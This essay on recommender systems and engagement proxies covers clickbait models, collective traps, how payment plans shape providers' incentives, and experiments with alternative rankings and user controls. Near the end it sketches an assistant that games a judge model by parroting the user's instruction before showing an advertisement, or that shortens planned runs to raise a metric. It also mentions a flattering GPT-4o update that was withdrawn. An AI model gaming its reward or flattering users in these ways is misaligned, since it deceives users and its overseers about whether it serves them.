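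### Creators who compete for the same slot

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models content creators who divide their effort between quality, which users like, and gaming tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but the tricks take less effort. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that she would not reject outright.

In a simple version with two creators, each unit of quality costs a creator 1 and each unit of clickbait costs 0.1. A unit of either adds 1 to engagement. The user's benefit from a video is 1 + quality − clickbait, and she rejects any video whose benefit is below zero. The creator whose video the platform shows earns 1, and the other earns nothing.

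A creator with 0.65 to spend could put it all into quality. The user would get a benefit of 1.65, but the video's engagement would be only 0.65. A rival could spend the same amount on a video with 0.5 of quality and 1.5 of clickbait. Its engagement would be 2 and the user's benefit would be zero, the minimum she would accept, so the platform would show it.

Quality and clickbait therefore rise together in this model, so even a carefully researched video will have a misleading title. Once a video has as much clickbait as the user will tolerate, its creator can add more only by also adding quality to keep the user from leaving.

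A rival could beat any fixed budget by spending slightly more, so in equilibrium each creator picks a budget at random, with every amount between 0 and 1 equally likely. A budget of 0.65 then wins 65% of the time, so the expected return just equals the amount spent. The table compares the resulting averages with those under two other rankings.

| Ranking | Cost of a unit of clickbait | Quality of the video shown | User's benefit | Each creator's profit |
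|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0 |
| At random | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| By quality | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |

With random ranking, creators have no reason to invest in either quality or clickbait. The user gets a plain video worth 1 to her, and each creator earns 0.5 on average. Users and creators would both be better off than under the engagement ranking, but neither can bring about the switch. A creator who gives up clickbait loses the slot, and a user who rejects the video gets nothing in its place.

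Making clickbait more expensive lowers the quality of what users see, because creators pay for both clickbait and quality from the same budget. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this can happen and suggest that disclosing the metric, which makes it cheaper to game, might therefore raise quality. In the table, though, the user's benefit rises slightly as quality falls, because she also sees less clickbait. Quality alone would be a poor measure of whether the change helped her.

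The evidence from real content is limited. Using survey data from the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, Immorlica and colleagues treated an author's anger as a way to game the recommender and the number of likes as a sign of quality. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked timeline and 0.09 in the chronological timeline. People may also like an angry tweet because they share the anger, in which case likes reflect the gaming as well as the quality.

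The provider may be stuck too. In this two-creator example, it gets the most engagement by ranking for engagement. But Immorlica and colleagues proved that when users differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, ranking by quality can bring more engagement once creators have adapted. A provider would have trouble discovering this, because the pool of videos would hardly change during a two-week test, and for any fixed pool, ranking by engagement gets the most engagement. The test would favour the existing ranking even if switching would increase engagement within a year. To rank by quality, the provider would also need a way to measure it directly, which it usually lacks.

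### Staying because everyone else does

Someone may also use a service mainly because being the only one to leave would be worse. If the runner's club arranges all its runs in an app that she dislikes, she can't delete the app without missing the runs. Every other member may dislike the app too and keep it for the same reason.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this kind of trap among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to give up their accounts for four weeks while others in their network stayed. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

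If a month in which nobody has TikTok counts as $0, a month in which everyone uses it is worth −$28 to the average user, and a month in which she alone has left is worth −$87. She stays because leaving alone would make her $59 worse off. A provider that looked only at that $59 would conclude that TikTok was doing her a lot of good.

The provider could be right that each user, taken separately, wants to stay, and no improvement in personalisation would reveal that users would prefer that everyone left. This is a different problem from misreading one person's clicks. The result comes from students and covers a month, so it may not hold for adults who use the same apps to run a business or keep in touch with family abroad.

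### Misreading or incentive

A mismatch may persist because the provider honestly misreads its users or because it profits from the mismatch. Haupt and colleagues assume a platform with no interests of its own, whereas Shirali assumes one that wants engagement for its own sake. The models produce lasting mismatches under both assumptions, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The two explanations predict different behaviour when a provider learns it has been wrong. A provider that was honestly mistaken should correct the error even if engagement falls. One that profits from the error should correct it only when the correction costs little or when users and regulators might notice. The errors themselves should also differ. Honest mistakes should sometimes reduce use, for instance when a briefing drops a topic the runner loves. If incentives matter, the provider will quickly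 find and fix those mistakes, and those that remain will mostly increase use.

The cases described earlier give mixed evidence on whether providers correct a misreading once they discover it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, although users had rated it well. The company seems to have been correcting an honest mistake, but public embarrassment also gave it a selfish reason to act. If X knew what angry replies were doing to people's feeds, as its former head of product said, then the mismatch continued after the company understood its mistake. His account doesn't show how long X waited or why.

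Platforms may also favour behavioural data because, as Kim and colleagues point out, it quickly yields a measure of success without input from users or decisions by editors. So a provider might keep a bad proxy even if it gained nothing from the extra clicks.

The explanations can also work together. Suppose a study of what users want costs $1 million, and acting on it would reduce revenue by $5 million a year. A provider that cares only about money won't commission the study, so its engineers can sincerely believe that people love the feed.

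Competition could change this calculation. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform whose users would do better with random recommendations may soon lose them if they have an alternative. But a rival that also ranks by engagement would attract the same kind of content, and the runner's club might not be on a platform with a better feed.

### How an assistant earns its money

If incentives sustain a mismatch, changing how a provider earns money should change the mismatch. Shirali gives the example of a chatbot whose provider charges for each call to the model. A student may benefit from a long conversation, as the provider does, but an engineer who wants a quick answer would be better off with a short one.

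Suppose the engineer's question takes two exchanges if the assistant answers directly and ten if it draws the conversation out. Each exchange costs the provider 1 cent to run. If the provider charges 2 cents per exchange, its profit is 2 cents from the short conversation and 10 cents from the long one. The profits are the same if each exchange instead carries an advertisement worth 2 cents. With a flat monthly fee, neither conversation brings in extra money, and the long one costs the provider 8 cents more.

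A subscription therefore removes the direct reason to prolong a conversation, but the provider still has to persuade the engineer to renew. She will probably decide by how satisfied she feels, which brings back the problems with approval ratings and could give the provider a reason to flatter its users. The provider also makes the most money from subscribers who hardly use the service, so it may accept an assistant that is less useful than it could be, as long as nobody cancels.

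How the provider is paid matters even more when an assistant acts without being asked. If the runner pays for each task, the provider earns money from a false alarm unless she complains. Under a flat fee, the provider pays for every unrequested search, so it has a reason to set the threshold for acting too high and miss some of her needs. If the provider takes a cut of purchases, as Meta plans to do with Muse, it earns money from offers that end in a sale, whether or not she needed them.

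These are only predictions from how each provider is paid, and real companies often mix several sources of income. They may also hold back to protect their reputation, or because their employees want the product to be good. To test the predictions, a provider could tune the same assistant separately for each of several payment plans, give the versions to similar groups of users, and compare how often each version makes offers that users later say they didn't need. If the rate were the same under every plan, misreading would be the more likely explanation.

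## What happens when the objective is changed

A new payment plan changes a provider's reasons for choosing a proxy, but its engineers still have to choose one. Instead of ranking the runner's briefing by clicks, they could use her stated satisfaction, whether she still uses it next month, or values she has named. They could also filter out certain posts or give her more buttons. Each option replaces clicks with another imperfect measurement, so we need to know what the new proxy is, what tests found and what it costs the provider.

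### Ranking by predicted survey answers

In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube reports that views fell 20% immediately when it added viewing time to its recommendations in 2012. The company kept the change, but later recognised that viewing time included late nights of random videos that people might regret. It now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers don't answer, so YouTube trains a model on the answers to predict everyone else's. YouTube's current help page, *Recommendations*, still lists satisfaction surveys among the feedback the company uses.

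YouTube says it has no set formula, but a simple version would multiply expected viewing time by the probability of a high rating. With invented numbers for the runner:

| Video | Expected minutes | Probability of 4 or 5 stars | Expected valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity documentary | 40 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Stretching routine | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Celebrity interview | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |

Ranking by viewing time alone would put the stretching routine last. Ranking by valued time would move it above the interview but not above the documentary, which is long enough to score higher even though she probably won't value it.

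The new proxy is a prediction of what a viewer would answer. YouTube checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. This would reveal inaccurate predictions, but not whether the people who answered are unlike other viewers or later change their minds.

The check could also miss errors in the top slots, where they matter most, because the highest predictions tend to be too high. The model might correctly predict a 60% approval rate across all surveyed videos but predict 90% for those in the top slots when the real rate is 75%. Engineers would see this only if they checked the top slots separately.

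YouTube deliberately overrides some viewers' stated satisfaction for the sake of accuracy, noting that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, human evaluators judge how authoritative a video is, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. YouTube also demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. After it began doing so in 2019, the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

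These changes seem to have done little harm to YouTube's business. Demoting salacious and tabloid content raised total viewing time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with not limiting it. YouTube also says that many advertisers avoid borderline videos, so it loses revenue when people watch them. But the company chose which results to publish, and its account doesn't show how much the surveys changed what people saw or whether viewers became more satisfied.

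*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) offers some support from other platforms. It came out of a workshop where experts from industry and academia reviewed the public evidence. They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, and that adding quality measures and surveys about individual items keeps even more of them. They also found that ranking changes can affect how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom have large effects on broader measures such as satisfaction or well-being. The runner might therefore rate more of her cards highly without being noticeably happier with the briefing.

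### Optimising for long-term return

A provider could also reward whatever brings users back. The runner may open gossip every morning in February, then abandon the briefing in April because it has become useless to her. A score based on whether she still uses the briefing after three months would reflect that loss, unlike one based on clicks.

Whether users return is difficult to optimise directly because the result arrives late and each user supplies little data. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so a two-week test may end before the effect appears. Detecting a small effect also requires many users. If 80% of users normally return after a month and a new ranking raises this to 80.5%, a provider needs about 100,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting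 the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Engineers may therefore go back to optimising a faster measure that seems to predict return, such as a survey answer or a completed video.

Return rates can also rise for the wrong reasons. People come back out of habit or because their running club uses the app, and optimizing over a longer horizon can reward a system for changing its users' tastes. An assistant that gets the runner through her half-marathon in April might lose her in May because she no longer needs a training plan, and a score based on return would count that as a failure. The provider could check for both errors by asking people who leave whether they got what they came for, and people who stay whether they would like to use the app less.

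### Ranking by the values a user states

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ordered users' feeds on X according to the users' values. They used the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues' study of X's ranking. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each value, and each user had a weight between −1 and 1 for each value. A post's total was the sum of its value scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value.

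Suppose the runner gives nature a weight of 1, caring 0.5 and wealth −0.5. A friend's note about a kingfisher's nest scores 2 for nature and 3 for caring, so its total is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. A shoe company's post about saving wild trails scores 5 for nature and 2 for wealth, so its total is 5 − 1 = 4 and it ranks first. A forecast of rain until nine gets 0, even if it is useful, because it expresses none of these values.

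In the first experiment, 141 Americans answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers took about 270 posts from each person's For You feed and showed two 20-post versions of the feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the person held strongly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. About 37% were right all four times, which only 6% would manage by guessing. They identified the feed in 89.7% of trials when it was ranked by caring, but in only 47.1% when it was ranked by avoiding upsetting others.

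In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised the resulting feed in 72.6% of trials when they had changed one slider and in 61.5% when they had changed more. More sliders let people describe more fully what they want, but make it harder to tell whether the feed matches what they asked for. When people could use all 19 sliders, the order of their feeds was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06.

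These results show that the settings changed the feeds in a way people could often see. Participants judged which feed matched the values, not which they would rather read, so the results don't show whether they preferred the new feeds. Each person also used the system in a single session, so a provider can't estimate from these experiments how much use it would lose or gain.

The language model's labels are the new proxy, and publishers could learn to write posts that earn favorable labels, as the shoe company's post suggests. Re-ranking also made all 19 values more prominent in the feeds on average, including many that users had not particularly asked for, because posts that express one value strongly often express others too.

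Such a feed may also echo what its user already believes. Someone who gives tradition more weight and tolerance less will see fewer posts that might change her mind. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can move a value from its usual level in the population, or adding widely appreciated posts that express opposing values. Either remedy overrides part of what the user asked for. A provider could at least track whether the range of values in a user's feed narrows over several months, and ask her again what she wants without showing her the old settings.

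The experiments could only reorder posts that X's engagement ranking had already selected. A platform could search all its posts, which would make the settings more powerful but also increase the risk of an echo chamber.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

A ranking can also limit the influence of a few very active accounts. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one, called "diversified extremity", gave a lower rank to posts from extreme users and "super-posters".

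Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The diversified feed consistently showed people less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. Its users also enjoyed Bluesky more than those on the engagement feed, but only after the election. Northwestern reports no such advantage over the newest-first feed, which also gave people a positive experience. A provider might therefore get much of the benefit by showing the latest posts first.

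Northwestern published two conflicting descriptions of how the new feed worked. The university's announcement says that the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), in Kellogg Insight, a publication of the university's business school, says that the feed did not moderate content and only reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement rankings amplify. The decline in toxic posts is unsurprising if the feed demoted them directly, but otherwise it suggests that a small number of accounts produced much of the toxicity.

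People on the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly more than the others, and Brady told Kellogg Insight that people did not leave the new feed out of boredom. This is encouraging for providers, but neither account includes figures for viewing time or revenue. Bluesky's users also lean left, and eight weeks is a short time to test such a change.

The diversified feed treats frequent or extreme posting as a sign that an account is unrepresentative. A flood-warning service that posts every ten minutes during a storm could look like a super-poster, while an activist could avoid detection by spreading the same angry posts over ten accounts. A provider could detect missed warnings by asking users what they wish they had seen, and detect evasion by measuring the toxicity of whole feeds as well as the activity of each account.

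### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues compared five alternative rankings simultaneously on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension changed desktop users' feeds, and the analysis covered 9,386 participants, including a control group. Two rankings moved up posts that expressed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of those also moved toxic posts down. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth added credible news, and the fifth added posts that challenged political stereotypes.

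Averaged over the five rankings, the treatment reduced a measure of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. X's own ranking therefore did not maximize use, at least among desktop users, and a provider may be wrong to assume that any change to its present ranking would reduce use.

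Users reported slightly worse experiences, though, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that negative news may have upset people or the additions may have displaced posts they found meaningful. On X, a provider that looked only at time spent and political hostility would have seen both improve and missed the worse experiences. The ranking that combined compassionate posts with fewer toxic ones reduced hostility without a statistically significant loss on the experience measure, so it looks like the better starting point for another test.

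### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested a simpler change. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group of them, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. A model estimated the share of human annotators who would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone might leave the discussion. The extension hid any text for which that estimate was above 0.3.

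This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies that these users would have seen and cut the average toxicity score by 73%. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. But they spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9.2%, and saw 2.3 fewer advertisements there, a fall of 27%.

At the price the researchers cite, $6.72 per thousand advertisements shown, the Facebook loss is about 1.5 cents per user per day. For 100 million similar users, it would be about $1.5 million a day. This estimate assumes that advertisers wouldn't pay more to appear in a less toxic feed, and it covers only desktop use. Users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related websites where the extension hid nothing, so a platform that hides toxic content may lose some of its users' time to competitors that don't.

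A provider could argue that people used Facebook less because the feed had become worse for them. To test this, the researchers showed 4,120 people different sets of posts. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read similar posts again when one was hateful, but profanity made no significant difference. Some toxic posts may therefore attract attention while leaving people worse off, though the evidence on welfare is mixed.

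A provider that would lose advertising revenue by hiding toxic posts has a reason to keep them visible, even if hiding them would help users. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) show that this incentive disappears in their model when users pay for a subscription, because users will pay less for a service with harmful content. The result does not account for network effects, such as a user staying because her friends do.

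A later experiment suggests that the toxicity score can itself be a harmful proxy. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in a study of 664 people. They expected that this could either help or harm mental health. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding an equal share of posts at random for some of the control group had no such effect, so the harm did not come simply from a shorter feed.

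Loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations, is the most likely explanation. People can learn what their friends are talking about even from a friend's rude post. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships. A score that measures only rudeness leaves out this social connection, and optimising that score may reduce the connection, just as optimising clicks reduced the runner's sleep.

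The finding comes from one working paper and needs to be replicated. People who had posts hidden from them were no more likely than the control group to report that their social media experience had changed, so a provider would have had to measure their mental health separately to detect the effect. The researchers suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions.

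### Buttons that change the feed

A provider can let users correct the ranking themselves instead of choosing a new objective for everyone. Mozilla's audit *Does This Button Work?* tested YouTube's controls with data from 22,722 volunteers. The table shows the share of unwanted recommendations that each control prevented.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Still shown, out of 100 |
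|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

All four controls had some effect, but even the best let through more than half of what users had tried to stop. Unwanted videos came back over time, and one participant told Mozilla that "you routinely have to prune things away". According to Engadget, some people watched videos while logged out or through a VPN, which hides their location, to keep those views from shaping their recommendations. The audit began several years ago, and YouTube may have changed the controls since.

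The most specific button worked best. If the runner blocks a channel, it is clear exactly what she doesn't want. A tap on "not interested" doesn't give her reason. If she taps it on a video about a footballer's divorce, a system that uses the narrowest interpretation will remove only that video and keep showing her similar ones, while one that uses the broadest might remove all football videos, even though she loves the sport. A follow-up question with three options would help if she is willing to answer it.

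The weight a recommender gives each tap also matters. If a user's tap on "not interested" subtracts 0.2 from a video's score and her long viewing history adds 0.8, the button has worked as designed but she will see no difference. The workshop on non-engagement signals found that people rarely use controls over ranking, but that when they do, their choices agree well with surveys and measures of quality. A provider that ignores these taps because they are rare discards some of its best evidence of what users want.

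Switching to a newest-first feed is a much stronger control because it removes the ranking altogether. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the newest-first feed greatly changed the mix of accounts people saw, but people used X more with the algorithm on. A provider therefore has a reason to offer the newest-first feed as an option rather than the default.

### Steering an assistant in writing

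Assistants built on language models can give users more precise control, because users can write down what they want. The runner might tell hers, "Training first. Keep gossip for the evening, unless rain is about to spoil my run." Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that written preferences could express conditions like these, which their sliders could not. They did not test this. Some evidence comes from ChatGPT Pulse, which many of OpenAI's student testers found useful only once they had told it what they wanted to see.

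A written preference can change the next morning's briefing without any retraining, but the assistant still has to interpret it. If a user preparing for a race asks to see training first, the assistant may count a story about a film star's marathon as training, or keep putting training first after the race is over. If engineers reward the assistant for following written preferences, and another model judges whether it has done so, the judge's verdict becomes the new proxy. The assistant could then learn to satisfy the judge without serving the user, for example by opening every briefing with "Since you asked for training first" and following it with an advertisement for running shoes.

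The provider, or a researcher with access, could audit such a control by giving the assistant the same 30 mornings of mail, news and calendar entries twice, with and without the runner's instruction, and counting how many of the five cards changed. People who hadn't seen the instruction's effect on the score would then judge which briefing followed it better. Repeating the test after the assistant has collected a few months of clicks would show whether those clicks had gradually begun to outweigh her instruction.

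### Monitoring a new proxy

Once a measure is part of the ranking score, a rise in it is weak evidence that users are better off, because the system has been trained to raise it. The provider therefore needs at least one measure that it never uses for ranking, and a group of users who stay on the old ranking for comparison. A ProMarket summary of the first toxicity experiment, written by one of the experiment's researchers, suggests that regulators could monitor the metrics that algorithms optimise and measure how well those metrics match users' long-term welfare.

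Suppose the briefing's provider starts ranking by predicted thumbs ratings in January but leaves a random 1% of its users on the old ranking. In June it asks people in both groups how many of their planned runs they completed, and keeps the answers out of the training data. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Cards rated that got a thumbs up | 50% | 62% |
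| Planned runs completed | 55% | 48% |

Judged by the ratings alone, the change would seem to have worked. Without the comparison group, the provider might blame the fall in completed runs on a wet spring. The provider would also need to contact people who rarely rate anything or have stopped using the briefing, since those it has served worst may be the least likely to answer.

The engineers might respond by adding completed runs to the score. The assistant could then raise the score by suggesting shorter runs or planning only runs it expects her to finish. The engineers would still need another way to measure whether she was ready for the race.
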